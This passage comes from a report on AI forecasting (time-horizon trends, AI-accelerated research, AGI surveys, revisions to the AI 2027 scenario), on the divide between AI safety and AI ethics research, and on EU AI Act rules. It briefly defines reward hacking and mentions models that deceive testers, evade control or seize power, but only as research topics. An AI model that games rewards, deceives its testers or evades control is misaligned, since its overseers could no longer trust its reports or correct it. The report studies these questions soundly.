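The trend may continue beyond the point where METR can measure it. METR would have to pay for seven weeks of work to time one person on a 270-hour task, and it would need many such tasks. Extrapolation is most useful over about a year, for work that resembles the tests, and is much less reliable for ordinary work. Naam found that the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

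### AI that speeds up AI research

Some forecasters reason from a cause of future progress, usually the prospect that AI will do AI research, instead of extrapolating past trends. Davidson divides this argument into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. As with Good's intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. In Davidson's argument, this has to happen with a fixed supply of chips.

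Sceptics mostly doubt that more labour will increase total effort much, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If a team spends half its time thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the team's speed.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development comes from one company, Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

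Davidson takes the result as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A doubling of speed contradicts economists who expected a shortage of computing power to limit progress almost immediately, but a shortage could still limit it later. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need ever more chips to discover them. METR foresaw no bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the question, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

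An argument of this kind supports a conditional forecast better than a date. One can have good reason to think that progress would speed up if AI did most AI research, without knowing when that will happen. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, but conditional questions distinguish people who doubt that AI will automate research from people who doubt that automation would matter much.

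### Current forecasts and their exact questions

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most careful recent survey on AGI. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

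The median expert gave an 80 percent probability and a date of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and a date of 2047.

These years assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent, not 50. It would reach 50 percent in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the years they gave for conditional probabilities of 50 and 75 percent. Both figures are approximate because median answers to separate questions do not combine exactly. The forecasts are also for when the panel will agree that a system qualifies, which could be some time after the first one does.

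Shane Legg of Google DeepMind expects his milestone, minimal AGI, much sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure. Minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do. It could arrive in 2027 and still not outperform the best tenth of lawyers and accountants at an affordable price, so Legg and the panel could both be right.

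Definitions explain only part of the gap. Kanchwala reports that Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. That standard is roughly as demanding as the panel's, but his date is about two decades earlier. Hassabis and Legg see unreleased models that most of the panel do not, and they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations of AI. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor affects their forecasts.

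Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff know more about how developers improve models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company.

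The wording of a question can by itself move a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

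Slow adoption cannot account for the 69-year gap between the two dates, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider only what would be feasible. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind. AI has changed so much since 2023 that neither date is a useful forecast now, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust any forecast date quoted without the question that respondents were asked.

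The Forecasting Research Institute revised the first report from its panel after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted a question about progress by 2030. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each description of that progress, but the institute treated those shares as the probability of each outcome. A panelist could expect 30 percent of the panel to call progress "rapid" while being certain that it would be moderate.

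### How past forecasts have done

Herbert Simon and other pioneers of AI expected too much too soon. Forecasters in the 2020s have more often expected too little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 percent. AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

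One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also underestimated how well models would score on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so their error on the olympiad was probably not just bad luck. Tournaments are the best check on a forecaster's skill for questions that close within a few years. They help much less with forecasts about AGI in 2050, because nobody has a record of scored forecasts over such a long period.

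The 2026 panel also had trouble forecasting METR's time horizon. At 80 percent success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' longer-range forecast, a median date of 2030 for 80 percent success on software tasks of eight hours or more, is harder to understand. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, while growth from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, thought that "or more" made the task much harder, or not compared their two answers.

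Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. By March, after a single new model had reached 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original figure, although it had by then switched to harder tasks.

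*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of recent years, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

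That change came partly from data showing that new models had kept to the faster trend, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. It also reflected his judgment about what the data meant. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

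In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain three times brings them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their normal speed. This method tracks actual work more closely than a benchmark does, but the forecaster still has to decide how large a speed-up would make the engineers dispensable.

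METR's assessment of Anthropic then brought the forecast dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive, probably in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

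Naam uses the same scenario as an example of failure. At 80 percent success, the horizons it projected are 111 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. Both assessments can be correct, because a company may speed up its research considerably with agents that still need frequent help. They disagree about which measure matters for the rest of the scenario. Naam's figures are strong evidence against 2027 if AI has to work alone for months before it can take over research, but much weaker evidence if many short, supervised tasks are enough.

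Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have moved by a year or more within a few months, and a ministry that plans around any one date should expect it to move again. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, so the revisions are no reason to ignore the project.

### Scenarios in place of a single forecast

Official bodies often decline to choose a date. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) distinguishes prediction, which estimates what is likely to happen, from foresight, which explores several possible futures and asks what people could do about each. It argues that a single prediction makes the future look fixed and can help cause what it predicts. For example, if investors believe that AI will automate research in 2027, they may pay for the data centres that make it possible. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if it alarms a government enough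 to intervene.

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) is an example of foresight. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes the OECD report's method, which was to extend existing trends, search for early signs of change, and map the forces that could speed up or slow down AI. The OECD report also projects the length of tasks AI might complete in science, software, web browsing and robotics, and labels the results as illustrations. From this it builds scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. It gives none of them a probability and concludes that the evidence cannot rule any of them out.

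Officials can use such scenarios to test a decision before making it. Suppose an education ministry is considering a ten-year contract for software that marks exams. If AI progress stalls, the contract may be good value, but if it accelerates, the software could be obsolete within two years. A shorter contract with a right to leave early would cost a little more but work tolerably well in every scenario. More generally, Xavier recommends policies that remain usable whether AI progress slows down, keeps its present pace or speeds up.

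Scenarios are less useful when no single policy suits all of them. A government deciding whether to build a costly safeguard against an unlikely disaster needs to know roughly how unlikely it is, and the OECD deliberately gives no probabilities. Without them, officials may treat every scenario as equally likely or plan for whichever is most convenient. They can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would make them favour one scenario over another. For example, they could agree to plan for acceleration if the time horizon passed 200 hours by the end of 2027, which it would do at the 3.6-month rate but not at the seven-month one.

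## Near-term and long-term concerns in research and public debate

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, probably in 2027. Many people would still call losing control of such a system a "long-term" risk and a biased hiring program a "near-term" one, although both could do harm in the same year. Researchers adopted these labels in the 2010s, when most of them thought advanced AI was decades away. The labels still influence who works with whom and which dangers people take seriously in public debate.

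### Two groups of researchers

The near-term group studied systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) traces the field of AI ethics to research on discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. In one well-known case, a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Near-term topics also came to include privacy, jobs and accidents with self-driving cars.

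The long-term group began with arguments about hypothetical machines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that superintelligence could end humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The field also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

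People concerned with near-term AI and those concerned with long-term AI were already at odds in October 2016, when the US government published its report on AI. That month, Baum (2016), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford as calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some people in the long-term group thought their subject was far more important than any present problem.

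### Four dimensions in one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels merge four separate choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: existing AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: effects that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
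- Extremity: effects of any size, or mainly the largest.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and writers often switch between dimensions within one definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Under these definitions, if very advanced AI arrived in 2027, the problems it caused would soon be both near-term and long-term.

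Three topics show how poorly the labels can fit. The placings take some judgment.

| Topic | Usual label | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting inequality caused by today's lending and welfare software | Near-term | Existing | Over decades | Errors well documented, lasting effects uncertain | Potentially large |
| A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | Long-term | Existing, or slightly more advanced | Within weeks of an attack | Low | Up to a pandemic |
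| AI agents that replace many office workers | Near-term | Somewhat more advanced | Over five to ten years | Moderate | Large, but no threat to human survival |

The "near-term" lending software could have the longest-lasting effects of the three, while the "long-term" pathogen could kill people soonest. A foundation that funds only near-term research might accept the lending project because the technology exists or reject it because the effects take decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that questions like this are overlooked. They describe most of their own work as being about the lasting effects of AI that exists or is not far off, because they think others have neglected this area.

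The labels also lead people to talk past each other. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem so early. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, suggested that no one could when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

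People often choose a topic based on how certain or how extreme the possible outcomes are. These considerations tend to conflict, since the most extreme outcomes are usually the least certain. Moral views also affect the choice. Someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may study discrimination regardless of what they expect from superintelligence. Someone else may study it because they think advanced AI is too far off to prepare for. A series of new AI capabilities could change the second person's mind but not the first's.

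The four dimensions tend to go together, so in 2020 the old labels were acceptable names for two clusters of topics. They work less well now that some forecasters expect very advanced AI within a year or two. Prunkl and Whittlestone's simplest recommendation is still useful: people who say "long-term" should specify whether they mean distant effects or advanced capabilities.

### Attempts to bring the two sides together

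Baum (2018) named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they had more in common than they thought. His *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* proposes a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting, and "societalists", who develop it to benefit society. Societalists on both sides could promote the same professional norms, policies, and research on making any AI more beneficial. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, since more researchers and officials cared about it.

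This gives the two sides a common opponent but does not help them divide a budget. A research council that can afford only one project still has to choose between two societalist proposals, one to audit a welfare algorithm and one to study deception by frontier models.

GCRI's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* summarises Baum's 2020 hypothesis that there is an intermediate period in which AI matters to both presentists and futurists. He considered defining this period by calendar years, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impact or urgency. He then looked for links between near-, medium- and long-term AI in four areas. The link was clearest for governance institutions, because a body set up for near-term AI may still exist when much more advanced AI arrives. Some military organisations were already paying attention to long-term AI. Baum could not tell whether efforts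 at collective action would last, or whether companies would find it profitable to develop the precursors of long-term AI.

Companies have since settled the last question by selling general-purpose models and using the same models to speed up their own research. Frontier models in 2026 fit Baum's hypothesis well, since presentists study their effects on workers and users, and futurists study them for signs of deception. But the two groups still seldom work together, so studying the same models has not been enough to reconcile them.

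Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that presentists, who focus on near-term concerns, and futurists, who focus on long-term ones, have practical reasons to follow each other's work. Futurists should care about policies and collaborations that begin with privacy or bias, because these may shape how governments later handle superhuman AI. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. A government that learns to inspect hiring software, for instance, gains inspectors, legal powers and experience in dealing with companies that withhold data. Much of that would help it inspect a frontier developer, but its methods for measuring bias would do little to show whether a model is deceiving its testers. The two groups therefore have good reason to read each other's work, but less reason to assume that progress on one set of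 problems brings progress on the other.

In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that presentists and futurists can cooperate on policy without agreeing on priorities. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, where it means that people agree on a particular action while disagreeing about the reasons for it. For example, presentists might support a duty to report serious AI incidents because it exposes discrimination, while futurists might support it because it gives early warning of systems that evade control.

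Such an agreement can break down when drafters have to write the details. For a reporting duty, they must define a serious incident. A threshold of ten deaths would exclude a benefits program that wrongly cut off 10,000 families, while a threshold low enough to include every unfair decision could produce so many reports that early warnings go unnoticed. Maas and Stix claim only that the method works for selected projects. It should work best where the reasons for a policy do not affect its wording, as with whistleblower protection.

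In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned whether AI's present harms are separate from its existential risks. An existential risk is usually defined as one that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, to which present harms can contribute. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

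Harms from AI keep accumulating only if damage outpaces repair. If institutions repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each year and AI adds a constant amount of new damage, the total levels off at ten times that yearly amount. It keeps growing only if AI adds more damage each year or if the damage slows repair, as when fake news makes people distrust the journalists who would expose it. Researchers who want to support the accumulative view need evidence of one or the other, and a long list of present harms isn't evidence of either. Some presentists may also object to this approach, because an unfairly refused loan is wrong whether or not it contributes to a catastrophe.

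### How separate the literatures are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords typical of safety or ethics, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one set of keywords, and as mixed if it matched both, which 9.5 percent did. They classified authors the same way and left anyone with only one paper out of the author network.

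They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed. The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to 83.1 percent if one ignores every collaboration that involved a mixed author, so the 83.1 percent figure seems to describe only the specialists. The separation among specialists is strong, since only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field if they had chosen partners from among themselves at random.

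Other results in the same study suggest a milder divide. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of it reflects the ordinary importance of prolific authors. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5 percent.

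In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, on how seriously each engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. Only 163 papers scored highly on either measure. Of these, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without debating the differences, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so, while safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the differences.

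Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh label the other 95.4 percent "disengagement" and describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show a refusal. A paper on how a model handles noisy images counts as disengaged even though its subject gives no reason to discuss fairness. The divide is clearer in the 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers that never mention the other field, although both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, fix misleading benchmarks, and give a system human values.

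The division between safety and ethics also does not match the one between future and existing AI. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and identified 2,182 on safety. Of these, 72 percent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, or training models to behave well. Researchers can do all of this work on existing models. Only 28 papers were mainly about biological risk, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or the control of untrustworthy models. These topics may make up a larger share of all safety research, since safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences. Even so, a funder who cut "long-term" safety research would mostly be cutting experiments on current systems.

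*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue run at MIT, contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026. It classifies risks by "timing", meaning the stage of a system's life at which they arise. Thirteen percent arise before deployment, 62 percent after it, and 25 percent in both phases or at an unspecified time. These figures do not separate near-term from long-term risks, because a hiring program that discriminates today and a future superintelligence that seizes power after its release both count as "post-deployment".

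The repository's classification by subject is more informative about the divide. More than three quarters of the documents cover failures of system safety, including AI that pursues its own goals, and more than three quarters cover socioeconomic or environmental harm. At least half must therefore cover both. The safety category also includes ordinary unreliability, so this overlap does not prove that half of the documents discuss superintelligence. Still, people who list AI's risks seem more likely to address both near-term and long-term concerns than people who research those risks.

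### Does talk of future AI displace present harms?

Crawford's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms has become a common argument in AI policy. It assumes that attention is scarce, that concern about either near-term or long-term dangers lowers concern about the other, and that policy follows attention. If any of these assumptions is false, talk of superintelligence could be mistaken or tiresome without leaving the victims of present harms worse off.

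Attention is scarce when an agenda is fixed. If a parliamentary committee spends two of its ten hearings on superintelligence, eight remain for everything else. But alarm about future AI may also persuade the committee to hold more hearings on AI. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but argues that people should generally assume claims of crowding out are false.

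Silva's figures allow a rough test of whether safety research has displaced ethics research. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 34 accepted papers to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, while ethics grew from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Safety overtook ethics without shrinking it, largely because AI conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. There are some signs of displacement, since the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 percent at the conferences on machine learning and language technology. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not been competing for the same students and grants, which paper counts can't rule out.

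*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether concern about one set of risks reduces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

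Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the content and not the writing. Across the three studies, participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

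Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms came in the May study, where ratings of the harms' impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the studies, and testing that many will produce a few false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, with a P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

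The larger June study found a rise of 0.11 points instead, which chance could easily explain. The margin of error, calculated from the reported P value, runs from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction is likely to be small. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

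The experiments are good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But they measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of repetition. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Nor did the experiments test the influence of lobbyists, who can change a bill without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the effects on agendas, funding and regulators remain an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than her paper's title, saying that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present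 ones.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. Its tests of messages on 1,063 people support the view that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, stories about superintelligence are a weak way to win over voters, although they may work better on ministers and investors.

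The evidence on whether policy follows attention is poor. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks they cover. The leading subjects were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, and neither discrimination nor loss of control came near the top. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the exercise, reports that the model misunderstood "governance failure" too badly for that result to be usable. The repository's *Risk subdomain* page adds that most of the documents are American proposals and that the model tended to find coverage where there was little. Counting documents also gives failed bills the same weight as funded laws.

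Individual institutions provide some better evidence. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their report, which looks like displacement, although they did so partly to complement the United Nations panel. Silva notes that most frontier developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. These frameworks supplement existing law, however, so a company without such a trigger must still obey laws against discrimination. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

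Displacement therefore seems plausible for particular budgets and agendas, but nobody has shown it for AI policy as a whole. A convincing test would track the staff, money and hearing time that one government gave to near-term and long-term problems before and after it took up frontier AI.

### The case against superintelligence narratives

Some critics worry less that warnings about superintelligence draw attention from other problems than about who benefits from them. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, are also racing to build it. He argues that the warnings make them seem indispensable, because only they claim to understand the danger. The warnings also turn questions about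 working conditions, surveillance and corporate power into technical problems about controlling a future machine, which only experts can discuss.

Like Pérez-Ortiz, O'Sullivan thinks that a prediction can help to cause what it predicts. Predictions that AGI is five to 20 years away place it near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to postpone accountability. Money and young researchers move to AGI, leaving other approaches to AI short of both. Effective altruist donors pay for research centres and help place sympathetic people in government. Investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but if not, the public may have to bear much of the cost of unneeded data centres.

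He cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as evidence that companies do not put safety first. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the directors who had opposed him left.

O'Sullivan writes that software sets the pace for warehouse workers and can dismiss those who fall behind. Poorly paid moderators, mostly in the global South, look at violent and abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it. These problems need political decisions rather than new science, but they seem trivial compared with the end of the world.

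Silva argues that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe depends on who suffers it. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its title or abstract, and only 11 percent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Research showing that filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English appeared as ethics research, although such filters are a safety measure. These patterns follow partly from Silva's definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. To reduce that problem, Silva also coded the words each abstract uses for racial harm, regardless of the paper's category, and found safety language in only three of 254 papers on race.

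Other sceptics criticise the concepts of AGI and superintelligence. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI because its definitions are "all over the map". The economist Glen Weyl, in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as human collectives. He thinks separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

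Defenders of these warnings can answer that a warning may be true even if a company profits from it. Such warnings also come from people who aren't selling AI, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google and considers takeover by a digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. O'Sullivan grants that theorists of superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk. His account of the companies' motives helps readers decide how far to trust what the companies say about their own products, but it can't establish whether the danger exists.

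His claim about regulation is also weaker than it looks. He argues that the story helps companies keep regulation minimal, but one of his main examples of its influence is President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the largest developers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. A critic could reply that heavy duties benefit large companies by keeping smaller ones out, but that is a different argument from his.

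Researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, as O'Sullivan notes, but forecasts in the 2020s have more often been too cautious. This makes the earlier failed predictions a poorer guide, though it does not prove that superintelligence is near.

*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million deaths on average, without counting future generations. This answers O'Sullivan's complaint that hypothetical future lives overshadow the people suffering today, because those people are among the potential victims.

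The risk of extinction from AI doesn't justify ignoring its present harms, since a government can restrict biometric surveillance while also paying for research on controlling AI. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true after an extinction, but people live with surveillance every day now. The case for putting extinction first also depends on its probability, which nobody can measure.

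The two sides agree more about remedies than about the problems. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over police use of face recognition, and public or cooperative ownership of some computing power. He also suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many futurists support both ideas for their own reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, have their own policy proposals. If a government required developers to demonstrate safety, officials would have to list the harms that developers must rule out, and O'Sullivan and Tegmark would probably put different harms first.

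## Rules triggered by use and by computing power

Officials who disagree about which harms of AI matter most can still agree on rules triggered by something observable. Some rules apply to an existing use of AI, such as sorting job applications. Others apply based on how much computation was used to train a model, which serves as a stand-in for abilities nobody has measured yet. Neither kind requires lawmakers to predict what AI will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds, while American laws on frontier models rely mainly on computation.

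### The EU's tiers of use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes its tiers, which depend on the risk a system poses:

- The Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
- High-risk uses are legal, but developers must manage the risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.
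- Some systems carry only a duty of transparency. The developer of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries no specific duties.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, marking exams, policing and deciding who gets a loan. The technology matters much less than the use. A program that spots fraudulent log-ins would normally be in the bottom tier, while one that assesses borrowers would be high-risk, even if both used the same method and the loan program were simpler.

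Regulators can write rules triggered by use without forecasting how capable AI will become. The same rules apply to a hiring program however well it reads applications, and the Commission can add uses to the list within the areas the list already covers. But these rules assume that a system has an intended use. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, such as writing a poem, ranking job applicants or helping a criminal write malicious code. A company that adapts such a model to rank applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's developer. The tiers do little about the malicious code, however, because no developer lists crime as an intended use.

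The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on these models during negotiations. The EU published the final Act in July 2024.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Under that chapter, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The governments at Bletchley had described frontier AI in almost the same words.

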